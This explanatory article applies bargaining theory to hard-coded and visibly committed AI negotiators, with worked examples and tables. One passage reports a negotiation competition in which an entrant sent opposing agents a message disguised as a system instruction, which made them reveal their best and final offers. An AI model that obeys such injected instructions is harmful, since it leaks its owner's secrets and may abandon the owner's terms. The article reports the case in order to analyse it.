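# Hard-coded and visibly committed AI negotiators: what happens when bargaining agents will not bend

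## What makes an AI negotiator inflexible?

Companies and individuals have begun to use AI negotiators, programs that exchange offers with another party and can accept or refuse a deal for their owner, whom economists call the principal. These programs are now usually built on large language models. Most negotiators, human or artificial, make concessions as they bargain, but an inflexible agent demands a fixed share of whatever is at stake and rejects anything less, however long the talks last.

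Economists have asked since the 1950s how a bargainer might gain by refusing to move. Their models usually assume that inflexible bargainers are rare and that nobody can recognise one on sight. Software weakens both assumptions, because a developer can copy one inflexible program into thousands of negotiations, and another party could in principle read its code. Whether inflexibility then helps the agent or only prevents agreement depends a good deal on what keeps the agent from changing its demand and how much the other side can find out about it.

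### Two agents and a dollar

In the standard setting, two agents, A and B, receive one dollar only if they agree on how to split it. Without a deal, each gets nothing unless it has an outside option, something it can collect by leaving, such as a rival's offer. Delay also makes a deal worth less. In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the theory, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) value a share x received at time t at e^(−rt)x, where the discount rate r measures impatience. If r is 0.1 per day, 50 cents is worth 50 cents if received today, about 45 if received tomorrow and about 25 if received in a week.

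Each agent announces a demand, written α. Suppose each demands 60 cents of the dollar. These demands are incompatible because they total $1.20, so one agent has to concede by accepting the other's demand and taking the remaining 40 cents. A flexible agent (the theory's "rational type") concedes or holds out depending on which it expects to leave it better off, whereas an inflexible agent never concedes. Fanning and Wolitzky list other names for the inflexible agent, including commitment type, obstinate type and irrational type, though its owner may have chosen the demand rationally.

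Now suppose B is flexible and knows how long A will hold out. Conceding at once gives B 40 cents. Waiting until A gives in at time t gives B 60 cents, worth 60e^(−0.1t) today, which is more than 40 if t is below ln(1.5)/0.1, or roughly four days. B should therefore wait if A will give in on day three, but concede immediately if A will give in on day six or never. In practice B does not know the date, so its choice depends on what it believes about A.

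### The advantage of being unable to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, started from this dependence on belief. Both sides would accept any deal within a certain range, and at every point in that range at least one of them could still concede a little more. Both know this, so logic alone cannot settle the outcome, and a bargainer concedes because he thinks the other will not. Schelling's solution was for one side to destroy its own ability to retreat, irrevocably and visibly. He wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea had come to him in graduate school and that he then saw it at work in years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

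In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. The seller won't believe the buyer if he just announces a limit of $16,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001, the house would now cost him $21,001 in all, $1,001 more than it is worth to him. He is now better off refusing any price above $16,000, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale can't gain by holding out for more.

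The buyer can get the same result by sending somebody else. Schelling imagined an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. Even if the seller convinces the agent that $18,000 is a fair price, he has no authority to pay it. In the dollar example, A's owner sends a messenger who may accept 60 cents or more and must otherwise go home, so B must choose between 40 cents and nothing.

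Schelling acknowledged that the device is fragile. If the seller does not know the agent's orders, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale. The seller can also get round many commitments, for example by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling argued that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to another person, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less inclined to give in.

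That last weakness matters more for AI agents than for directors who meet twice a year. A program may be unable to accept 59 cents even though its owner could change that limit in a minute. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), players can commit because they would lose something by conceding, and their own demands partly determine how far they can commit. An owner who can edit an instruction in private may lose almost nothing by conceding.

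### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose A asks for 60 cents and B proposes an even split. A repeats its demand. B then offers 55 cents if they finish today, and A replies, "Sixty, and that will not change." B now has to decide what to do, and A's replies are consistent with three quite different kinds of opponent.

A may be hard-coded, meaning that its program or instructions set its demand at 60 cents and nothing said in the conversation can lower it. B would accept 40 cents if it knew this, but A's owner has given it no way to know. The instruction therefore gives A none of the leverage Schelling had in mind, and it may well prevent a deal. B should look for the person who can change the number. Failing that, it has to estimate how likely an agent of this sort is to be hard-coded (the prior, z, in the theory) and raise that estimate as A keeps refusing.

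The case is much simpler if A makes a visible commitment, meaning that it sends proof that it cannot accept less, and B can check that proof before answering. B then has no reason to argue or delay, since the 40 cents on offer today will be worth only 36 tomorrow. It should accept now, or leave if its outside option pays more than 40 cents. The proof could be code, or a contract with a large enough penalty for accepting less, as long as B can read the contract and A cannot quietly cancel it.

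Alternatively, nothing holds A to 60 except its present disposition, and it might drop to 55 in its next message. If A is merely stubborn, B should push by repeating its offer, setting a deadline, or letting a day go by. With the numbers above, B gains by waiting if it expects A to give in within four days, and it loses badly by treating A's stubbornness as final.

Hard-coding and visibility are separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other. A merely stubborn agent has neither, but B cannot tell this from what the agent says. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether a negotiator uses such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. He was writing about people, and the judgment is probably harder with AI agents because we know less about what drives them.

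### Where the firmness comes from

The simplest source of inflexibility is a fixed number in ordinary software, with no AI involved. eBay's Best Offer feature lets sellers invite buyers to propose a price below the listed one. A seller may set two limits in advance, which buyers do not see. eBay then accepts any offer at or above the upper limit, declines any offer below the lower one and leaves the seller to answer those in between. After an automatic refusal, the buyer can make a higher offer, up to a total of three per item in most categories, and the seller can still send a counteroffer. If the two limits were equal, the software alone would behave just like the inflexible agent of the theory, but the seller could still negotiate.

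Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, describe these automatic responses as a way to save time. This is a useful corrective to Schelling, because it shows that sellers can end up with a rigid agent for convenience, without meaning to intimidate buyers, and a hidden threshold could hardly intimidate them anyway. The same data, from 2012 and 2013, also suggest how buyers respond to a refusal. Of 25.4 million negotiations, 45% ended in agreement. Sellers declined 40% of first offers without naming another price, and buyers made a new offer after only 37% of those refusals, although the site's rules allowed them to. The figures do not separate automatic refusals from those that sellers made by hand, and many of the buyers who left may have had no more to spend.

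A spending limit, by contrast, restricts what an agent can agree to without fixing what it demands. In October 2026 Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a gateway through which customers' AI assistants can buy from the retailer. According to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026), customer profiles planned for that November would let people cap what an assistant spends and revoke its access. If A's owner lets it give away at most 40 cents, A can't accept less than 60, but it can still open at 80 and come down. If the other side can see the cap, it also learns how far the agent can go. Schelling's buyer avoided this problem by setting his ceiling at a price that suited him very well, but a shopper guarding against runaway purchases will probably set a much higher limit.

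Corporate purchasing systems combine such limits with real discretion. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish tools that only assist a human negotiator from semi-autonomous systems, which adjust terms within set limits, and fully autonomous ones, which negotiate from start to finish "within guardrails". They place Walmart in the fully autonomous group because its AI settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. Earlier, around 2023, Walmart used a chatbot from the firm Pactum only for minor contracts with suppliers of equipment for its own use, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. Pactum said the chatbot reached deals with 68% of suppliers and saved Walmart an average of 3%.

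The agent can close a deal alone, but it cannot go past its guardrails, and a supplier who runs into one has no obvious way to tell it from an opening position. The 68% deal rate does not show how rigid the system was. Some of the failed negotiations may have hit a hard limit, but in others there may have been no price that suited both sides, or the supplier may have lost interest. Negotiating with many suppliers at once may also make the agent firmer. Pactum's software could negotiate with 2,000 at once, a figure also reported in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, and Schelling had argued that the advantage goes to whoever can point to many other negotiations that a concession would spoil. His argument applies only if suppliers learn what the others got, because otherwise a concession to one would not affect negotiations with the rest.

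The shipping company Maersk gives its system less freedom. Revilla and Saenz report that the AI obtained better prices after more rounds with a given supplier, but a human expert approves the final agreement. A supplier who dislikes the AI's answer can appeal to that expert, whereas Schelling's board was useful to the buyer because it could not meet.

The owner of a language-model agent can also write firmness into its prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before it talks to anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a staff marketplace held in December 2025, agents running on the company's model, Claude, haggled over employees' belongings, with $100 to spend for each participant. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that Claude first interviewed each participant about minimum acceptable prices and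 preferred negotiating style. According to NDTV, Anthropic then turned the 69 employees' answers into a custom prompt for each agent.

A language model will often obey a minimum price written in its prompt, but unlike eBay's threshold, which software enforces, the prompt can't stop the model from offering less unless the developer adds a separate check on outgoing offers. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a negotiation competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which 278 people wrote prompts that made their agents warm, dominant or both. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) recounts that one entrant told its agent to win by "ruthless tactics". Another got opposing agents to disclose their best and final offers by sending them a message disguised as a system instruction. If an opponent's message can make a model reveal its owner's secrets,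 it might also make the model abandon its owner's price, in which case a ban on concessions would be much less firm than its wording suggests.

Finally, an agent may be firm because of habits left by training, even if nobody told it to be. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Language models refuse low offers much as people do, unless they are instructed to act as pure maximisers, so in effect they have a minimum demand that no owner chose. The best-known habit left by training, though, is conceding too early, which the paper suggests may come from training on human ratings that tend to reward agreeable answers.

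Such habits differ between models. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two Llama models in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. One model bid exactly its valuation in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only one of 30. Both models were small and an auction is not haggling, but it still seems right to warn that a company that upgrades the model behind its agent may change how the agent bargains without noticing, and that the other side will have even less chance to notice.

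B could check some sources of A's inflexibility more easily than others. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025 for communication between agents with different owners, B sees A's messages but not its prompt or internal state. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a layer that inspects messages in transit and blocks those that break the negotiation's rules, for instance by moving a fixed deadline, but it deliberately does not restrict each agent's concession strategy. To verify a prompt, B would need A's owner to disclose it and prove that the agent is running on it. A trained habit is even harder to verify because there is no text to disclose. B could learn which model A uses and experiment on a copy, but this would show only how likely A is to behave in a certain way. Thresholds and spending limits are the easiest to check because a platform often holds the number and could vouch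 for it. eBay could easily show buyers the seller's lower limit, but the limit would not be a commitment as long as the seller remained free to send a counteroffer below it.

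## Why does a possibly inflexible opponent turn bargaining into a waiting contest?

If B cannot check A's program or the instructions from A's owner, it can judge A only by what A does, and a flexible agent can refuse 55 cents just as easily as an inflexible one. A flexible A may therefore gain by pretending to be inflexible, and B can do the same. In the standard model, this means that after the opening demands, each agent can only wait for the other to give in first. Economists call this contest a war of attrition.

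### When only one agent might be inflexible

Roger Myerson solved the simpler half of the problem in his textbook *Game Theory* (1991). Everyone knows that B is flexible, but there is, say, a 5% chance that A is inflexible and will always demand 60 cents. The agents take turns making offers. Myerson showed that if they make offers quickly enough, A gets very nearly 60 cents with hardly any delay, even if it is flexible. This holds for any probability of inflexibility above zero, whichever agent is more patient.

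Fanning and Wolitzky explain that B turns down 40 cents only if it thinks A may soon soften. Each time A fails to soften, B must raise its estimate of the chance that A is inflexible, until eventually B is sure and accepts the 40 cents.

We still need to show that B will give in soon. Suppose it won't, and consider the last day before it does. A flexible A can get 60 cents by waiting until the end of that day, which is worth 54 at the start of the day at a discount rate of 0.1 per day, so B can get at most 46 by settling then. If B waits through the first 22 hours, whatever it gets afterwards is worth at most 37 cents as seen from the start of the day, when it could have had 40 by giving in. B will therefore wait only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that A softens during those 22 hours.

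The same calculation applies to the last two hours, then to the last ten minutes, and so on. To justify waiting through each stretch, B needs about the same chance that A will soften during it. After eight stretches, the probability that A is still holding out would have to be below 4%. But A is inflexible with probability 5%, so B cannot rationally wait through all eight. When offers come fast enough, any delay would contain eight such stretches, so B gives in almost at once.

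Some experimental evidence supports this logic. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a laboratory game in which one subject made all the offers and there was no final round. Most pairs came close to an immediate equal split, whereas people who play a single take-it-or-leave-it round settle on less equal shares. That would make sense if the proposers suspected that the other person would never accept less than half.

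### When either agent might be inflexible

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model bargaining in which each agent may be inflexible and knows only its own type. Agent i is inflexible with prior probability z_i, in which case it insists on a share α_i. The two demands are incompatible, and neither agent has an outside option.

Suppose both inflexible types would demand 60 cents, and a flexible A considers proposing a compromise that gives itself 55. An inflexible A would never do that, so B would learn that A is flexible, while A still wouldn't know whether B is. This is Myerson's situation with the roles reversed, and B can get its 60 cents almost immediately by standing firm. A then gets about 40 cents, the same as if it had given in. Levin (2006) writes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of teaching notes on the model, that showing flexibility "basically means admitting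 defeat". A flexible agent's only sensible moves are therefore to repeat the inflexible agent's demand or to accept the other side's.

Abreu and Gul prove that this holds whether the agents take turns, make offers at the same time or follow an irregular schedule, provided that both can make offers often. This is useful for software because an outsider rarely knows the exact protocol two programs follow.

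People copy inflexible opponents, but less than the model predicts. In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues, also described by Fanning and Wolitzky, subjects bargained with either another person or a computer that would not change its demand, and did not know which. They made the computer's demand more often than subjects who knew they faced a person. Many still asked for an equal split, and agreement took longer than the theory implies. The claim that any compromise amounts to surrender has less support. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, a lecture that reviews evidence from strikes and eBay, Wolitzky (2024) says that real bargainers split the difference much more often than they give in completely.

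### How fast each agent gives in

A flexible A must now decide whether to take 40 cents or wait a little longer. Waiting costs it the interest on those 40 cents, which is 4 cents a day at a discount rate of 0.1. If B gives in meanwhile, A gets 60 cents instead of 40 and so gains 20. Waiting and conceding are equally good if B gives in at a rate of 4/20, or 20% a day. For any pair of demands, the same balance is

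r_i(1 − α_j) = λ_j(α_i + α_j − 1),

which gives j's concession rate:

λ_j = r_i(1 − α_j) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

Here λ_j is the rate at which j concedes from the point of view of i, who doesn't know whether j is flexible. Since only a flexible agent ever concedes, a flexible j must concede at a higher rate than λ_j. If B is equally likely to be flexible or inflexible, a flexible B must concede at 40% a day for the average to be 20%.

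Wolitzky's lecture shows why the contest has to settle at this balance. If B were certain not to concede for the next few hours, A would do better to concede at the start of that period than at the end. With A not conceding later in the period, B would have no reason to wait either. Nor can B have a sizeable chance of conceding at one particular moment, such as noon on day three. A would then refuse to concede just before noon, and B, gaining nothing from those last minutes, would rather have conceded earlier. After the opening moment, the chance that each agent has conceded must therefore rise gradually, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting.

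Oddly, B's concession rate in the formula depends on A's impatience and not on B's own. If A becomes more impatient, B must give in faster to make waiting worthwhile for A. This helps B, because an agent that was likely to give in quickly soon looks inflexible if it doesn't.

### The race to certainty

Let F_j(t) be the probability that j has conceded by time t. If j has not conceded, Bayes' rule puts its reputation at z_j/(1 − F_j(t)). With a constant concession rate and no concession at the very start, this equals z_j·e^(λ_j·t), so reputation grows like money at compound interest. It reaches 1 after a time

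T_j = −ln(z_j)/λ_j.

If an agent's reputation for inflexibility grows at a continuous rate of 20% a day, a prior of 5% rises to 14% after five days and 37% after ten, and reaches certainty on day fifteen. A prior of 50% reaches certainty in three and a half days.

Both reputations must nevertheless reach 1 at the same moment. If A's reached 1 first, a flexible B would then be sure that A will never move and would concede immediately. But a flexible A would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand to collect the 60 cents from B. A's reputation would then stop rising before it reached 1, which contradicts the assumption that it got there first.

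The slower agent can catch up only at the very start, by conceding at once with some probability. If it does not concede, its reputation jumps, because some of the flexible agents have dropped out. The jump has to be just large enough for the two reputations to reach 1 together. When i is the faster agent, this requires z_j·e^(λ_j·T_i)/(1 − F_j(0)) = 1, and putting in the value of T_i gives

F_j(0) = max{0, 1 − z_j·z_i^(−λ_j/λ_i)}.

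The two agents cannot both have a chance of conceding at the start, because each would then do better to wait an instant and see whether the other had conceded.

Now suppose both agents demand 60 cents and discount at the same rate, and the prior probability of being inflexible is 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. Because the concession rates are equal, the formula simplifies to 1 − z_B/z_A. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses the same form for its benchmark. B concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability that it is inflexible rises from 5% to 50%, matching A's, and the waiting contest that follows lasts at most three and a half days. A flexible A expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 cents. A flexible B expects 40 cents, the same as it would get by conceding immediately.

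A truly inflexible agent does worse than a flexible one in the same position, because it can't give in at the end of the contest. By the same formulas, an inflexible A gets just under 57 cents on average and an inflexible B only 26. With probability 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, both are inflexible and the negotiation ends in a permanent impasse. A flexible A gets its 58 cents because B suspects it might be inflexible, so an owner who could choose would want a flexible agent that looks hard-coded.

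An agent's strength depends on its patience and its demand as well as on the prior probability that it is inflexible. A more patient agent, or one that demands less, convinces its opponent that it is inflexible sooner, relative to how quickly the opponent convinces it. If A asks for less, B loses more by waiting, so A has to concede at a higher rate to keep B willing to wait. If A still has not conceded, B therefore becomes convinced sooner that A is inflexible.

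### When inflexible agents are very rare

The advantage of the smaller demand becomes overwhelming as inflexible agents become rare. Suppose A demands 60 cents and B demands 70, and they are equally patient and have the same prior probability of being inflexible. A's concession rate is then a third higher than B's. With priors of 5%, B concedes at once with probability 53%. This rises to 82% with priors of 0.1% and 97% with priors of one in a million. Smaller priors make the contest longer, which gives A's reputation for inflexibility more time to outgrow B's. In a long enough contest, this outweighs any fixed ratio between the priors, so B could start out ten times as likely as A to be inflexible and still lose.

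Abreu and Gul then let flexible agents choose which inflexible type to copy from a large set of possible demands. B will not copy a demand of 70 cents if that would make it concede immediately. If the two are equally patient, A can secure close to half the dollar by demanding 50 cents, because any incompatible demand from B would be greedier and would lose the race. B can do the same. More generally, agent i can secure a share close to r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r_i is agent i's discount rate. The two shares add up to the whole dollar, so nothing is left to lose through delay. If B discounts at 0.2 per day and A at 0.1, they settle at once, with about 67 cents for A and 33 for B.

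Ariel Rubinstein derived the same shares in 1982 from a model with no inflexible agents. His bargainers know everything about each other and alternate offers. Each proposer offers just enough that the other side would gain nothing by refusing and making a counteroffer, so the other side accepts the first offer. With equal discount rates of 0.1 and a day between offers, the first proposer gets 52.5 cents, and its advantage vanishes as the interval shrinks.

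The two theories agree on the shares only when both sides respond equally fast. In Rubinstein's model, if A could make a counteroffer in half the time B needs, A would get two-thirds of the dollar, even if both took only milliseconds. Abreu and Gul regard this dependence on speed as a weakness, and in their model response speed makes no difference once both agents can make offers often.

The result depends on two conditions. The priors must shrink at comparable rates, because an agent that is far less likely to be inflexible than its opponent loses. The set of possible demands must also be varied. If each agent's only inflexible type demands 60 cents and both agents are equally patient, neither side loses the race, however rare those types become. They wait two and a half days on average, which costs them a combined 20 cents of the dollar. Abreu and Gul treat such exact symmetry as a coincidence,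 but it would be more likely if both owners had bought their negotiator from the same supplier.

### What the result depends on

Abreu and Gul's model takes each inflexible agent's demand as given. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets stubborn bargainers choose their opening demand, after which they cannot back down. For example, Theresa May set public "red lines" for Brexit knowing better than her counterparts how much retreating would hurt her. When such bargainers are rare, there is no longer a single predicted outcome. Equally placed agents might split the dollar at once, wait so long that most of it is lost, or end up anywhere in between. In Abreu and Gul's model, a demand that no inflexible type makes must come from a flexible agent, so there is only one way to interpret it. Once stubborn agents can choose, the other side may read an unexpected demand as weakness, and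 the fear of that reading can sustain almost any pattern of demands. Hard-coded negotiators probably fit Sanktjohanser's model, since an owner usually chooses the program's demand with some thought for what the other side will do.

An agent's announced demand may also differ from its real limit, as with an eBay seller who has a hidden threshold below the listed price. Abreu and Gul consider a type that demands one amount but accepts 80% of it. If an inflexible A demands 60 cents and secretly accepts 48, B may offer 48 to find out whether A is inflexible. An inflexible A accepts, while a flexible A refuses and then negotiates for 50 as in Rubinstein's model, so the details of the protocol matter again. Fanning and Wolitzky discuss agents that stand firm for a long time and then give in. If these agents outnumber the truly inflexible ones who make the same demand, the other side does better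 to wait.

A second assumption is independence, meaning that A's type reveals nothing about B's and that neither agent's type matters outside this one negotiation. The first part could fail if both agents came from the same supplier, because a flexible A might infer from its own programming that B was probably flexible too. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a failure of the second part, using a model in which one central agent bargains with two others at the same time and is inflexible towards either both or neither. If the central agent concedes to one opponent, the other learns that it is flexible, so conceding to one means conceding to both. When one of the opponents starts with the highest reputation of the three, the central agent never gains from this link and can lose by it, while the opponent with the weaker reputation may benefit. A company that runs one program in thousands of negotiations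 could face the same problem if its counterparties can see each other's results.

Both agents must also know the priors, and know that the other knows them. In the worked case, B makes an opening concession with probability 0.9 because both sides agree that A has a 50% chance of being inflexible and B has a 5% chance. If B wrongly put A's chance at 5% too, it would think the two were evenly matched and make no opening concession, and A would wait for one that never came. Such errors matter less when inflexible agents are very rare, since neither prior affects the limiting shares, and more when those agents are common. Fanning and Wolitzky also report the share a bargainer can guarantee itself if it cannot predict the other side's strategy, provided the other side still believes the prior. That share is 1/(1 − ln z), where z is the prior, or 25 cents of a dollar at a prior of 5%. The bargainer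 secures it by raising its demand over time to make up for the delay.

Finally, neither agent can inspect the other's type. In the worked case, a flexible A expects 18 cents more than the 40 it could get by conceding, and this gain exists only because B cannot tell whether A is flexible.

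## What happens when inflexible agents are common?

Theorists usually study the limit as z, the prior probability that an agent is inflexible, approaches zero. In that limit, the agents' shares depend on little except their patience. Software could easily make z much larger. If one company in five bought a negotiator with a fixed minimum price, z would be 0.2. The waiting contest works the same way at any z, and Abreu and Gul note that many of their results do not depend on how large z is. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser argue that even models of human bargaining should set z well above zero, since only about a third of eBay negotiations end in immediate agreement.

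### Two equally matched agents

Suppose A and B both demand α and have the same discount rate r and prior z. Their reputations grow at the same pace, so neither has to concede at the start. A flexible agent can get 1 − α immediately by conceding, and it is indifferent between doing that and holding out. Its expected payoff is therefore 1 − α whatever z is. For example, if both demand 60 cents, it expects 40 cents.

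An inflexible agent collects something only if the other side concedes. The other side does so at the rate λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1) until time T = −ln(z)/λ, by which point every flexible agent has given in. The inflexible agent's expected payoff is

α ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−(λ+r)t) dt = α · λ/(λ + r) · (1 − e^(−(λ+r)T)).

With this value of λ, the term α · λ/(λ + r) equals 1 − α, and e^(−(λ+r)T) equals z^(α/(1−α)). The payoff is therefore

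(1 − α)(1 − z^(α/(1−α))),

which is below 1 − α for every positive z. The difference is the late 1 − α that a flexible agent can still collect at time T if its opponent turns out to be inflexible.

Both agents are inflexible with probability z², and then they never agree. For demands of 60 cents and a discount rate of 0.1 per day, the results in cents are:

| Prior z | Flexible agent expects | Inflexible agent expects | Lost through delay | Lost through impasse | Total loss | Longest wait before a deal |
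|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 23 days |
| 0.1 | 40 | 38.7 | 19.3 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 11.5 days |
| 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 25.0 | 34.1 | 3.5 days |
| 0.9 | 40 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 13 hours |

When inflexible agents are rare, nearly all the waste comes from flexible agents trying to outlast each other. As the share of inflexible agents, z, rises, flexible agents concede sooner because each has good reason to think the other will never move. When z is 0.9, any pair that reaches a deal does so within 13 hours, but 81% of pairs never reach one. Impasse causes more loss than delay once slightly more than a third of agents are inflexible.

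Remedies for slow bargaining therefore do little for a population of hard-coded agents. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a mediator who privately asks each side whether it would accept a compromise. The mediator announces the compromise only if both agree, and sometimes stays silent even then. If the two sides are equally placed and care only about their average payoff, this improves on direct bargaining only when the share that inflexible agents demand is larger than the probability that an agent is inflexible. If inflexible agents demand 60 cents of each dollar, for example, such a mediator can't help once more than 60% of agents are inflexible.

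### An advantage that only one side can have

An agent that is more likely to be inflexible than its opponent still has an advantage when inflexible agents are common. If A and B make equal demands and are equally patient, B concedes at the start with probability 1 − z_B/z_A, where z_A and z_B are the prior probabilities that each is inflexible. This depends only on the ratio of the priors, so A's advantage is the same when they are 0.9 and 0.45 as when they are 0.02 and 0.01.

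To see what this means for a market, imagine that buyers draw their agents from one pool and sellers from another. Everyone knows what share of each pool is inflexible, but nobody can recognise an individual agent. All agents demand 60 cents. Averaging over flexible and inflexible agents gives these payoffs in cents:

| Inflexible buyers | Inflexible sellers | Average buyer | Average seller | Total loss |
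|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 39.9 | 39.9 | 20.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 54.4 | 36.6 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 90% | 9.3 | 9.3 | 81.5 |

If only the buyers adopt inflexible agents, they gain more than 14 cents each and the sellers lose about 3 cents. The total loss falls because nearly all flexible sellers concede at once instead of waiting. If the sellers also adopt inflexible agents, the ratio of priors returns to 1, the opening concession disappears, and both sides end up with about 9 cents.

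The sellers would have done better to accept their 37 cents. This makes the situation a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The side that adopts inflexible agents first gains, provided the other side notices and does not adopt them too. The worst outcome is most likely if both sides buy their agents at about the same time, before either can see what the other has done.

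An individual owner's interest differs from the group's. When 90% of buyers' agents and 10% of sellers' agents are inflexible, an inflexible buyer's agent earns 54 cents on average and a flexible one earns 58. As before, an owner does better with an agent that looks hard-coded but can still retreat. But if every owner chose a flexible agent for this reason, the pool would soon lose the reputation for inflexibility that gives flexible agents their advantage.

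### Why greedy agents need modest ones

One reason inflexible agents survive is that they need few resources. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that flexible behaviour carries a small penalty because it is more sophisticated. This seems reasonable for software, since a fixed threshold needs almost no computing, whereas an agent that keeps revising its beliefs about its opponent needs more computing and probably more supervision.

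In this model, agents from a large population meet at random and bargain. A population is stable if all the types in it earn the same on average and any small group of newcomers with a different demand would earn less. Every stable population includes inflexible agents, however small the cost of flexibility, because the advantage of being flexible shrinks towards zero as inflexible agents become rare. For equally matched agents, this advantage is (1 − α)z^(α/(1−α)) before subtracting the cost of flexibility, where α is the share each agent demands and z is the proportion of agents who are inflexible. If flexibility costs 1 cent per negotiation and every agent demands 60 cents of a dollar, inflexible agents do better until they make up about 9% of the population. If it costs 5 cents, they do better until they make up 25%.

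Even that mixture would not last, because somebody could introduce a simple program that demands only 40 cents. Any agent that wants 60 can accept this at once, so the program collects at least 40 cents from everyone without delay. It also avoids the cost of flexibility, and so earns more than either of the other types. Abreu and Sethi's main finding is that whenever inflexible agents demanding α survive, others demanding exactly 1 − α must survive alongside them. The agents with the smaller demand also discourage larger ones, since a newcomer that demanded 70 cents could not make a deal with an agent that insists on 40.

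A simplified calculation shows how much such a population can waste. It leaves out the flexible agents and assumes that two modest agents who meet share whatever neither has demanded. Greedy and modest agents then earn the same when a share 2α − 1 of the population is greedy. With demands of 60 and 40 cents, 20% are greedy, 4% of meetings end in impasse and everyone earns 48 cents on average. With demands of 90 and 10 cents, 80% are greedy, 64% of meetings end in impasse and everyone earns 18 cents on average. Both populations are equally stable, so competition among agents need not remove the wasteful one. Fanning and Wolitzky report the same pattern for the full model, in which a stable population can form around any demand above half but approaches efficiency only as that demand approaches half.

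There is some evidence of modest types among people. In their laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model, Embrey and colleagues found subjects whose opening demands left room for the inflexible demand. AI agents may not settle into the same balance. Owners would have to replace their agents often enough for earnings to affect which types are common, and an owner whose agent keeps failing to reach agreement may never learn that a lower demand would have earned more.

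### When the demand comes before the commitment

The inflexible agents discussed so far arrive with their demands already fixed. In *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (Kambe, 1994), both agents are still flexible when they name their demands. Agent i then becomes committed to its demand with probability z_i, and the other agent can't see whether this has happened. An opening demand reveals nothing about commitment, because the agent making it does not yet know whether it will be able to lower it later.

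According to Fanning and Wolitzky, the agents then choose demands that add up to exactly one dollar and would tie in the race to certainty. A tie means that −ln(z_i)/λ_i = −ln(z_j)/λ_j. Putting in the concession rates gives

r_i(1 − α_j)ln z_i = r_j(1 − α_i)ln z_j.

Since α_i + α_j = 1, this becomes r_i·α_i·ln z_i = r_j·α_j·ln z_j, and so

α_i = r_j·ln z_j / (r_i·ln z_i + r_j·ln z_j).

Fanning and Wolitzky print ln z_i in the numerator, apparently a typo, since it does not satisfy their equation. If both agents are equally patient and the priors are 50% for A and 5% for B, A asks for 81 cents, B asks for 19, and they agree at once.

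They also agree at once if both priors are 90%, each asking for 50 cents. If A asked for 60 instead, the demands would clash, and A would be slower to convince the other, so B would make no opening concession. If A remained flexible, it could still retreat and take 50 cents. But nine times in ten it would be stuck, with an expected payoff of about 6 cents. On average, A would get about 10 cents instead of 50. A high risk of getting stuck therefore makes agents careful, whereas in the earlier table the same risk destroyed most of the dollar.

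The published version, Kambe's *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), states the result for small probabilities of stubbornness, while Fanning and Wolitzky say that it extends to large ones. The argument above doesn't require small probabilities, but both sides must know both of them. An owner who misjudges them may ask for slightly too much and will then usually lose the deal, given a 90% chance of being unable to retreat.

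The realistic order depends on how an AI agent becomes inflexible. Sanktjohanser compares Abreu and Gul's inflexible bargainer to an employee who is sent to deliver his manager's demand and cannot negotiate or report back. A hard-coded agent is in that position if its demand comes from an old template or a rule for all customers, and nobody has reconsidered it for this negotiation. In that case, the losses in the first table apply.

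Kambe's order fits cases where the constraint arrives after the opening demand. Sanktjohanser's example is a company that limits a manager's discretion after a disappointing fundraising round. A language model could be another example if it sometimes sticks to the first figure it names and its owner can't predict when. That owner would be wise to have it open with a modest figure.

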